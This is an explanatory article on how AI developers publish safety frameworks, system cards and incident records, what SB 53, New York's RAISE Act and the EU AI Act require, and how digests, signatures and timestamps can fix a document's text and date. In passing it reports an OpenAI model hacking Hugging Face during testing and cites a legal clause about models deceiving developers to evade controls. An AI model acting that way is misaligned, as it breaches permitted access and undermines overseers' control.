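# Verifiable public disclosure of AI developers' governance documents and system records

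## What developers disclose and what a reader can check

Verifiable public disclosure, in AI governance, is the practice of publishing a developer's safety rules, test results and incident records so that outsiders can check them. The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now publish a good deal about the dangers they test for and what they found. They mostly publish on their own websites, where they can later edit or remove pages, and readers usually have to trust the company that the contents are accurate. Cryptography can easily show that a document has not changed since a certain day, but it is harder to show that the contents were accurate on that day.

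In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) set out an early version of the idea, developed from an April 2019 workshop. They argued that outsiders could not hold AI companies to the ethics principles the companies had adopted. They called for verifiable claims, which are falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can test against evidence. To support such claims, they proposed software and hardware tools as well as institutional measures such as outside audits and incident sharing. One of the software tools was the audit trail, a traceable log of the steps in building and running a system, and they cited the flight recorder as a precedent. They thought audit trails were still immature in AI and acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified.

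### The records

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for assessing severe risks from its models and acting on them. Regulators, customers and journalists rely on it to hold the developer to its commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, eleven other companies followed, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on these frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the twelve companies' frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for releasing a model. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which stronger protections become necessary. Eight give conditions for halting development. The second *International AI Safety Report*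 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most such risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law.

Companies base decisions on the wording of these documents, and the wording changes. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting that framework. A reader will need the framework's text as it stood on 1 September to judge the Astra decision later.

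A developer publishes a system card, or model card, with a particular model to report its capabilities, tests, limits and safeguards. Researchers at Google proposed the format in 2019, and Hugging Face, a public repository of downloadable AI models, made it a standard part of each model's page. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) points out that the readers are often developers too, who build the model into their own products and have to show that those products comply with laws and standards.

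A risk report is a newer kind of document with a wider scope. In version 3.4 of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to explain in its Risk Reports how its models' abilities, the ways someone could misuse them and the safeguards in place together determine the overall level of risk. It redacts some passages before publishing the reports, such as those on training methods and partner organisations, and aims to have independent outsiders review them.

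Evaluation results are the scores and findings from tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The developer or an outside evaluator writes them up, often in a system card. Customers use them to compare models, and developers use them to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold in their own safety frameworks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies and found that developers tend to disclose plenty of results but too little about their methods for anyone else to reproduce them. No company adequately explained how much its training data overlapped with the tests. This is a serious gap because a model that has already seen the questions will score too well.

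A model specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, is a developer's statement of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* accompanied an edition that OpenAI released on 29 October 2026 at a web address containing the date. OpenAI also keeps a changelog on GitHub, a site that hosts files and preserves their edit history. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) goes through the entries and dates the previous edition to 18 August. A system prompt is the standing instruction that a product's operator places before every conversation, and users do not normally see it unless the company publishes it. Researchers and users consult both texts to work out whether an odd answer was intentional.

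A model version record shows which model served users under which name, and between which dates. The developer's engineers keep it, and anyone who wants to repeat a test or investigate a complaint needs it. An incident report describes something that went wrong. The developer, the victim or an outside investigator writes it, and regulators and rival developers read it to prevent similar incidents. For example, OpenAI recently disclosed that its AI had hacked Hugging Face during testing. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* links this disclosure to the growing scrutiny of how well developers control their models.

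### How uneven the records are

Developers do not agree on what to include in these documents or what to call it, which makes the documents hard to compare. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five frontier models (Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5) and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and counted 947 different section names. Usage information appeared under 97 headings, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and the licence under eight. The paper also reports that developers rarely update the documentation after a major change to the model, and that many number their versions inconsistently or not at all.

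Among the 100 Hugging Face cards, more than 90 per cent covered architecture, computing needs and performance measures. About 65 per cent addressed safety evaluation, often superficially, and about 20 per cent addressed interpretability, the study of why a model gives the answers it does. The paper says safety-critical categories often fall below half, but of the rates it gives, only interpretability does. Mamirov and his co-authors then had three language models grade the public documentation of 50 models by majority vote, for less than three dollars in total. The larger laboratories received about 80 per cent of the possible score, and most other providers received less than 60 per cent. The grading rewards specific, substantive text, so a detailed card full of false statements would score well.

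*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 376 had fields specific to safety. But the safety sections often consisted of a disclaimer that the model "may generate harmful content", with no test procedure or observed failure that a reader could try to reproduce. The number of downloads explained less than one per cent of the variation in how much governance documentation a model had.

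Developers are not steadily disclosing more. The average score in the index by Wan and colleagues fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Some of that drop may come from changes to the index, since the team rewrote many of its indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But some of it came from companies disclosing less. For example, AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

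### Seven questions

"Can I trust this document?" is really several questions, and a good answer to one of them is no help with the next.

1. Is the text unchanged? Anthropic (2026) keeps a page with eight dated versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, up to May 2026, and marked-up comparisons for four of them. This is good practice. Still, Anthropic hosts both the old versions and the comparisons, so a reader who kept no copy of version 2.1 depends on Anthropic for what was in it.

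2. Who issued it? Anyone can make a PDF with a company's logo on it, and a genuine document may reach a reader through a leak, a mirror site or a forwarded email.

3. When did it exist? A threshold that a developer fixed before running a test means much more than one it chose after seeing the score.

4. Does everyone see the same version? A web server can send different pages to different visitors, by country or by account, and neither visitor will notice.

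5. Is anything missing? A blacked-out paragraph at least shows where the gap is. A failed test that the developer never mentioned leaves no trace in the document.

6. Does it describe the model in use? OpenAI acknowledged, as CNA reported, that its current models do not yet fully reflect the October Model Spec. In its own published tests OpenAI puts its later GPT-5 models in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance with the Spec, and cautions that older models score lower partly because the Spec has changed since it trained them.

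7. Is it true? In October 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. It judged the risk of a large underestimate to be low. The scores could have been authentic, dated and complete and still too low.

Cryptography can show with near certainty whether a text has changed and which key signed it. With help from outside parties, it can also show that a text existed by a certain date and that everyone is looking at the same copy. It can reveal that a record was removed from a list, but not that a record was never entered. Linking a document to a running model requires further evidence, some of it from the hardware. Checking whether the document's contents are true requires access, repeated tests and people willing to report what they saw. Here "verify"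 has the looser sense that Brundage and colleagues gave it, which is to provide evidence that makes a claim more or less likely.

### Digests, signatures and trees

A hash function is a procedure that turns any file, of any length, into a short string of fixed length, the digest. The same file always gives the same digest. One common function, SHA-256, gives 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. Feed it the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and the digest begins d7a8fbb3. Add a full stop at the end and it begins ef537f25, and the rest is just as different. The function runs in one direction only: nobody knows a practical way to work back from a digest to the file, other than guessing files and trying them. Nor has anyone found two files with the same SHA-256 digest, and a brute-force search would take something like 2^128 attempts. (Researchers have managed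 it for two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1, so the choice of function matters.)

A reader who recorded the digest of a system card in March can recompute it in October to see whether even one character has changed. The calculation takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary laptop. A mismatch shows that something changed, but the reader needs the old text to tell whether the change was, say, a corrected typo or a weakened promise.

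A digital signature links a document to a particular key, which a digest alone does not do. The issuer generates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. To sign a document, the issuer's software computes the document's digest and combines it with the private key to produce a short value, the signature. Anyone with the document, the signature and the public key can then check that someone used the private key to sign exactly that text. The reader still needs a reliable source to confirm that the key belongs to Anthropic or OpenAI, and anyone who steals the private key can produce equally valid signatures. The issuer can also backdate a document before signing it, so proving the date requires a timestamp from someone else.

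Keeping a separate digest for each of hundreds of records is inconvenient. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, combines the digests into one. For example, a developer might have four records: a safety framework (A), a system card (B), a set of evaluation results (C) and an incident report (D). H is the hash function, and "+" means joining two digests end to end.

```
                  root = H(p + q)
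                 /               \
        p = H(a + b)           q = H(c + d)
         /       \              /       \
    a = H(A)   b = H(B)    c = H(C)   d = H(D)
```

Suppose someone changes "will" to "may" in one sentence of the system card. The digest b changes completely. Because b goes into p, and p goes into the root, those change too, while a, c, d and q stay the same. A reader who wrote down only the old root can see that one of the four records is different, and a reader who kept the whole tree can follow the mismatch down the left side to B. To hide the edit, a forger would have to find an altered card with the same digest as the original, or a similar match higher in the tree, and nobody can carry out that search.

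The tree also lets someone who holds only the system card and the root confirm that the card belongs to the set, without seeing the other three records. They need two more digests, a and q, to recompute the root and compare it with the one they hold. The number of extra digests grows slowly with the number of records, reaching about twenty for a million.

### Who does what

These tools involve five roles. The issuer, normally the developer, signs and publishes the record. A log operator keeps a public list of records, builds a Merkle tree over them and publishes its root each time the list grows. A witness is an independent party that countersigns the root, so that the operator cannot show one history to a regulator and a different one to a journalist. A monitor regularly reads the list or the developer's website and reports unexpected entries or unannounced edits. A checker is anyone outside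 the developer, such as a reporter with a PDF or a hospital deciding whether to buy, who tests a particular disclosure.

Signing and hashing take the issuer almost no effort, but a monitor has to keep reading the log for years, usually without finding anything wrong. If nobody reads the log, it will still preserve the evidence of a bad edit, but no one will notice. One organisation can take on several of the roles, and a university group might well act as both monitor and checker. But the same organisation should not be issuer, log operator and witness, because a witness's countersignature is useful only if the witness has no reason to help the operator hide an entry.

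## What the law makes developers publish and lets them withhold

Until recently, AI developers mostly decided for themselves which records to publish. California changed this with Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York has since passed a similar law, and the European Union has its own rules for general-purpose models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison that runs to June 2026, finds that the strictest state bills failed and that those that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice. The required documents are therefore familiar: a safety framework, a report with each model, and incident reports. The laws differ mainly in who can read these documents.

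### What SB 53 makes public

The act covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, and the heavier duties apply only to large developers. Outsiders can often find out a company's revenue but rarely how much computing went into a training run. The legislature told the state's Department of Technology to review these definitions every year from 2027, and to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws, has the full text.

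A large developer must write, implement, comply with and "clearly and conspicuously publish" on its website a safety framework, which California calls a frontier AI framework. It must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using its models inside the company. The act is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only incidents to which a model contributed by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

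The act does not set the thresholds or define which safeguards are good enough. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards and just requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. A framework with weak promises can therefore be lawful. The developer's own wording becomes the standard the state can hold it to, so a checker needs the exact text.

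The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification "within 30 days". A developer could therefore loosen a safeguard on the first of the month, release a model under the looser rule a week later, and publish the change at the end of the month without missing the deadline. The developer also initially decides whether a change is material, and it does not have to explain changes it considers minor. It does not have to keep the old version online either.

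Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before, or at the same time as, it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put all of this in a system card. Because the act requires only summaries, a developer can comply without publishing enough about its methods for anyone to repeat the tests.

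The developer has considerable say over when a modification is substantial, because its framework has to explain how it decides. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dispute of this kind, based on findings by the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the release it brought out Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model. She was measuring Google against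 its own safety framework rather than SB 53, but the same disagreement could decide whether the act requires a report.

### What goes only to the state

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for development or evaluation. A developer that uses a powerful model only in-house therefore does not have to publish a transparency report for it. However, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

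Frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The act counts four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals model weights, and a person is injured or killed;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
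- the developer loses control of a model, and a person is injured or killed;
- a model deceives its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

These thresholds are high, and a serious, newsworthy failure can easily fall outside the definition. When OpenAI's AI hacked Hugging Face during testing, for example, the company would have had to report it only if the breach met the deception clause, hurt someone, or did damage on a catastrophic scale.

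Both kinds of filing are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists cannot get them through a records request. The legislature reasoned that the details could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From 1 January 2027, the Office must give the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymised and aggregated form. Readers will probably be unable to match an incident to a company or tell whether a particular company reported any.

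### What a developer may redact

SB 53 allows a developer to redact the documents it must publish only where this is "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for redacting allows, and "retain the unredacted information for five years". Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces the codified text, which has the same wording.

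Suppose a developer removes two paragraphs on how its filters detect questions about pathogens. It could write that it has removed a description of a biological safeguard because publishing it would help people evade the safeguard. A reader would know what sort of passage is missing and the developer's stated reason for removing it, but could not check that the missing paragraphs were about filters.

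The retention rule gives her limited help. The act does not specify when the five years begin, though the natural reading is the date of publication. The developer keeps the text in its own files and does not have to deposit a copy with anyone. If the Attorney General asks for the passage in 2029, the state has to trust that nobody has edited it. Cryptographic redaction could remove the need for that trust, but the act does not require it.

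The rules on justification and retention do not apply to a test that the developer leaves out of a summary entirely, though an omission that makes the summary misleading might still violate the act's ban on false statements.

As written, Anthropic's voluntary policy goes further than the statute here. According to GovAI, version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy requires an outside review when a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic judges its redactions to the Risk Report to be significant. The reviewer must assess whether the redactions materially change the report's conclusions. But GovAI considers "highly capable" a very high bar, and Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that its models did not yet require external review.

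### False statements and penalties

No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it has implemented or complied with its framework. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The wording in AGORA's copy is not limited to documents the act requires, so it seems to cover blog posts and interviews too. This is probably the most useful rule in the act for a checker, because a dated copy of a false safety claim could be evidence of a violation.

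This evidence would be hard to use. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as having "High" cybersecurity capability. Gallagher reports that OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the standard in its framework. OpenAI argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require protections against misalignment only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released. In court, a developer in this position would presumably argue that it had read its own rules reasonably and in good faith.

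The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The act does not explain how to count violations when, say, a misleading page stays online for six months. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic transparency report, but they face no civil penalty under the act for failing to do so.

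ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes the more basic complaint that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI, an advocacy group, expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped them. Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who regards the lack of prescription as arguably a strength because the technology is changing too quickly for legislators to set good standards. That is a fair argument against writing technical thresholds into a statute, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to keep good records, since the way to date and preserve a document does not change with each new model.

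### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows California's approach by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and lawmakers amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53. It is stricter than SB 53 in some respects. Developers must report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) and WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) between them. As of December 2026, registration is under way and the other duties are about to start. If New York publishes its register, outsiders will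 have a list of covered companies, which SB 53 does not give them.

Congress could still override both states' laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and in March 2026 the White House recommended pre-empting state AI laws. Gallagher notes that the recommendations included no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification.

The European Union requires more documentation than California, but most of it goes to officials. Under the AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must keep technical documentation on how it built and tested the model. It must give this to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, or to national authorities when they ask. The company must also give a separate set of information to businesses that build on the model and publish a summary of its training content.

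The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Their developers must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office a safety framework and, normally before release, a Model Report on each model's risks. They need to publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can leave out sensitive material. The AI Office may therefore see much more than California's officials do, but the European public has a weaker claim to the framework itself than Californians do.

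The EU duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

| Law | Document | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework and material changes | Public |
| SB 53 | Transparency report for each deployed model | Public |
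| SB 53 | Summaries of risk from internal use | State only |
| SB 53 | Critical incident reports | State; later an anonymised report to the Legislature and Governor |
| RAISE Act | Safety framework | Public |
| RAISE Act | Incident reports and registration | State |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| EU AI Act | Information for businesses building on the model | Those businesses |
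| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | Public |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident reports | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Safety framework and Model Report | AI Office; summaries to the public where necessary |

### No digests, signatures or public archive

SB 53 does not require a developer to publish a digest, sign a document, obtain a timestamp or keep old versions online. It requires a model's release date in a transparency report and the date of an incident in a report to the state, but no date on the framework. Even the 30-day rule is hard to check, because the act does not make the developer publish the date it changed its framework or the date it posted the new text.

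New York's act does not appear to require any of these tools either. The European rules come closest. Developers that sign the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice agree to keep previous versions of their model documentation for ten years after the model's release and to protect the records from unintended alteration. The standard form has a field for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash if the developer distributes the model's files. But that hash would identify the model, not the document about it. The developer keeps the old versions for the authorities, so the public gets no archive of them.

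All three laws allow a developer to do more than they require. For example, a company could post a digest and a timestamp with its framework, though none of the laws requires it to.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

A checker who finds a developer's safety rules still has to establish whether those rules bind it. Anthropic, for example, has two sets. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the bill would formalise. On 19 December, less than two weeks before the act took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying. Anthropic said the new document would serve as its framework for SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible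 Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

The two documents cover different sets of dangers. In July 2026 Anthropic listed the subjects of the Compliance Framework as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research and development. A reporter investigating Anthropic's promises about cyberattacks would not find a cyber threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy, the better-known document. Someone interested in automated AI research would have to start with that policy, which is voluntary.

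A developer's own policy and its legal compliance documents can use the same term differently. In a footnote to version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense of the most severe harms, such as existential threats. The policy does not adopt California's definition, which sets thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Anthropic addresses that definition in separate compliance documents. A statement that catastrophic risk is low could therefore be true in one document and false in another.

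Gallagher sees the arrangement as a way to keep legal commitments to a minimum. In her account, the Compliance Framework is much thinner than the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the detailed promises. The framework sets out tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them, and its commitments are vague and leave a lot to Anthropic's discretion. She argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against the framework because it designed the document to be easy to pass. She also notes that in February 2026 Anthropic went on to drop the voluntary policy's commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

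Anthropic says the documents serve different purposes. It wants the Responsible Scaling Policy to focus on the measures that matter most for the worst risks, and to reflect what it considers best practice even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. In its view, having the policy also meet every legal obligation would make it longer and less focused. Anthropic published its reasons for the February change, chiefly that a developer that paused alone would let less careful competitors set the pace. GovAI's reviewers were rather negative about the new version at first but became more positive, partly because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep promises that the company would not follow in practice.

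Both accounts can be right, because SB 53 gives developers a reason to split their commitments this way. A large developer can be penalized for not following its own framework, so each specific promise it adds there increases its legal risk. A careful lawyer would advise it to promise little in the framework and put more ambitious commitments in another document. The critics are right that the law then enforces the weaker text. But if California had made the Responsible Scaling Policy binding, Anthropic might have written a weaker policy.

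The public can sometimes learn at least as much from a voluntary document as from a legally required one. GovAI notes that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly the kind of information expected in SB 53's quarterly filings on internal use. California keeps those filings confidential, but Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with some redactions. The reports cover internally deployed models when Anthropic decides that these pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

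A materially false statement in the Responsible Scaling Policy about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk could still break SB 53, even though the policy is described as "voluntary". The act also defines a frontier AI framework by its function, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and contains no provision making the developer's choice of label decisive. The Attorney General might argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy fits that definition as well. Anthropic could reasonably reply that it has published another document for the purpose and has expressly declined to use the statutory definition in this one.

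A checker should therefore establish which document contains the promise before alleging a breach. If the promise is in the Compliance Framework, breaking it can lead to a penalty, and a material change to it triggers the 30-day rule. If it is only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, the consequences are mostly reputational, unless Anthropic has also made a false statement about it. The checker then needs the version in force on the day in question. Anthropic issued five versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The Compliance Framework was awkward to preserve from the start. Soon after its release, one reader complained that it was hard to download or copy text from.

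## Fixing the text, author and date of a document

A developer can make its safety framework much easier to check than the law requires. To do so, it chooses one file as the official text, computes the file's digest, signs it, has outsiders timestamp it and publishes the evidence. Once someone has set up the keys and software, this probably takes a few minutes per document. A reader can then confirm that the text is unchanged, that a particular key signed it and that it existed by a certain date.

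### Choosing the file and its form

Developers often publish the same framework as both a web page and a PDF, and the two versions can come to differ. The developer should name one as authoritative to prevent later disputes over which wording applies.

A digest is computed from a file's bytes, so two files that look identical on screen can have different digests. The SHA-256 digest of the text "Hello World!" begins 7f83b165. A sample file from the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd contains the same text followed by an invisible line break, and its digest begins 03ba204e. To avoid mistaking such differences for changes in wording, the publisher and the checker need a canonical form, an agreed way of writing the content as bytes. For plain text, the rules might specify the character encoding, the kind of line break and how accented letters are stored.

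JSON, a format for structured data such as evaluation scores, needs stricter rules because the same data can be written in different ways that produce different digests. One program may write the fields in alphabetical order and another in order of entry. Programs may also use different spacing or write a score of 0.5 as 0.50. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published standard, fixes the order, spacing and number format. The developer should state that it used the scheme, and the checker's software should apply it before hashing.

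PDFs have no canonical form in common use. Exporting a document twice usually produces two different files, because the software writes the export time and a new identifier into each. The developer should export the PDF once and treat that exact file as the original. If someone corrects a typo and exports it again, the result is a new version that needs its own evidence.

A web page is the worst choice because its digest can change between two visits even if nobody has edited the framework. The server often builds the page anew for each visitor, with cookie notices and session codes. It is better to offer a fixed file for download and describe the page as a convenience copy. If the developer offers only a page, a checker can still save it and hash the saved copy, but another reader who saves the page will probably get a different digest, and they will have to compare the text itself.

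### Signing, stamping and publishing

Suppose the authoritative file is framework-v2.pdf. Its first page should give the version number and effective date, so that the signature covers them too. The developer computes the file's SHA-256 digest and signs the file. The developer should save the signature as a separate file, because adding it to the PDF would change the digest.

Readers need to get the developer's public key from somewhere other than the page with the framework, because an intruder who replaced the framework could also replace a key on the same page. A certificate can help, since it is a signed statement from an outside company, called a certificate authority, that a key belongs to a named organisation. The developer should keep the private key on a hardware device that never releases it.

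Next, the developer obtains timestamps for both the PDF and the signature. A stamp on the PDF alone would date the text, but the developer might have signed it a year later. It then publishes everything together:

```
framework-v2.pdf            the authoritative text
framework-v2.pdf.sig        the developer's signature
framework-v2.pdf.tsr        timestamp authority's token for the text
framework-v2.pdf.sig.tsr    timestamp authority's token for the signature
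framework-v2.pdf.ots        OpenTimestamps proof for the text
framework-v2.pdf.sig.ots    OpenTimestamps proof for the signature
README.txt                  digest, hash function, key details, instructions
```

Finally, someone should download the whole set on a computer that has never held the originals and follow the published instructions. This helps the developer catch simple mistakes before outside readers do. For example, the website's software may have compressed the PDF during the upload, or a colleague may have stamped the last draft instead of the final text. Either mistake would make an authentic document fail its checks.

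### A token from a timestamp authority

A timestamp authority is an organisation that signs statements that it saw a particular digest at a particular time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out the usual protocol, which engineers call RFC 3161.

The developer's software sends the authority the digest and the name of the hash function, but not the document. It should also send a nonce, a large random number that it uses only once. The authority checks that the digest has the right length and must not examine it in any other way. It replies with a token containing the digest, the time, a serial number, the nonce and a reference to the policy under which it issues stamps. It signs the token with a key that it uses only for this purpose. The developer's software then checks the signature, the digest and the nonce. A matching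 nonce shows that the reply is new rather than a replayed copy of an old one.

Whoever requests the token should also ask the authority to include its certificate. Otherwise the token will not contain it, and a checker may struggle to find the certificate years later.

A token can include the accuracy of its time. If the time is 14:30:00 and the accuracy is one second, the authority made the token between 14:29:59 and 14:30:01. A checker can tell which of two such tokens came first only if their times are more than two seconds apart or the authority guarantees the order of its tokens.

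The authority never sees the text, so a developer can timestamp a framework before publishing it without revealing its contents. But the checker has to trust the authority's clock, staff and protection of its signing key, since a dishonest authority could sign a false time.

### OpenTimestamps

Todd's OpenTimestamps, which he rewrote and released in 2016, uses Bitcoin instead of an authority. Bitcoin is a digital currency. Many independent computers store its transaction history, which grows by one block of transactions roughly every ten minutes. Each block starts with an 80-byte header that contains an approximate time, the root of a Merkle tree over the block's transactions and the digest of the previous header. Computers must make an enormous number of attempts to produce a valid block. To add a digest to an old block, a forger would have to redo that work for that block and every later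 one.

A separate Bitcoin transaction for every document would be slow and expensive, so OpenTimestamps combines them:

1. The developer's software hashes the document, adds random bytes to the digest and hashes the result again. It sends this new digest to two public servers.
2. Each server gathers all the digests that arrive within a second into a Merkle tree.
3. The servers later combine many of these trees and place the final root in a Bitcoin transaction.
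4. The developer's software collects the path from the document to the block header and saves it in the .ots file.

A checker's software repeats each hashing step along the path and compares the result with the Merkle root in the block header. For Todd's "Hello World!" file, the path leads to block 358,391, from 28 May 2015.

The developer gets an .ots file in about a second, but the file is incomplete because the servers take a few hours to record the timestamp in Bitcoin. The developer should then run the program's upgrade command, which saves the complete proof in the file. If the developer forgets and both servers later close, the incomplete file may be worthless. The servers cannot forge a date, however, because the date comes from Bitcoin.

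Bitcoin block times are approximate. In *Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps*, Todd (2016) estimates that they are very likely right to within two or three hours and almost certainly to within a day. This was his own judgement, and he asked other Bitcoin developers to review his method for reading them.

One transaction can cover any number of documents, so users pay nothing. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reports that Todd stamped all 750 million of the Archive's files this way. A large developer could easily stamp every document it has published.

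| | RFC 3161 token | OpenTimestamps proof |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the checker trusts | The authority's clock, staff and key | The Bitcoin network, and whoever supplies the block headers |
| Precision | As the token or policy states, often about a second | Two or three hours, almost certainly within a day |
| Wait | Usually seconds | About a second for a promise, a few hours for the proof |
| Cost | Free from some authorities; others charge | Free to the user |
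| Lifetime | Until the key or an algorithm fails, unless someone renews it | As long as the hash functions hold and people keep the block headers |

A careful developer would get both a timestamp token from an authority and a Bitcoin proof. The token gives a precise time and, in Europe, can have a special legal status. The Bitcoin proof would remain valid even if the authority's key were stolen. A checker who wants to rely on as few people as possible can verify the proof by running Bitcoin's own software. Looking up the block on a website is easier but requires trusting the website.

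### A threshold edited from 20 to 50

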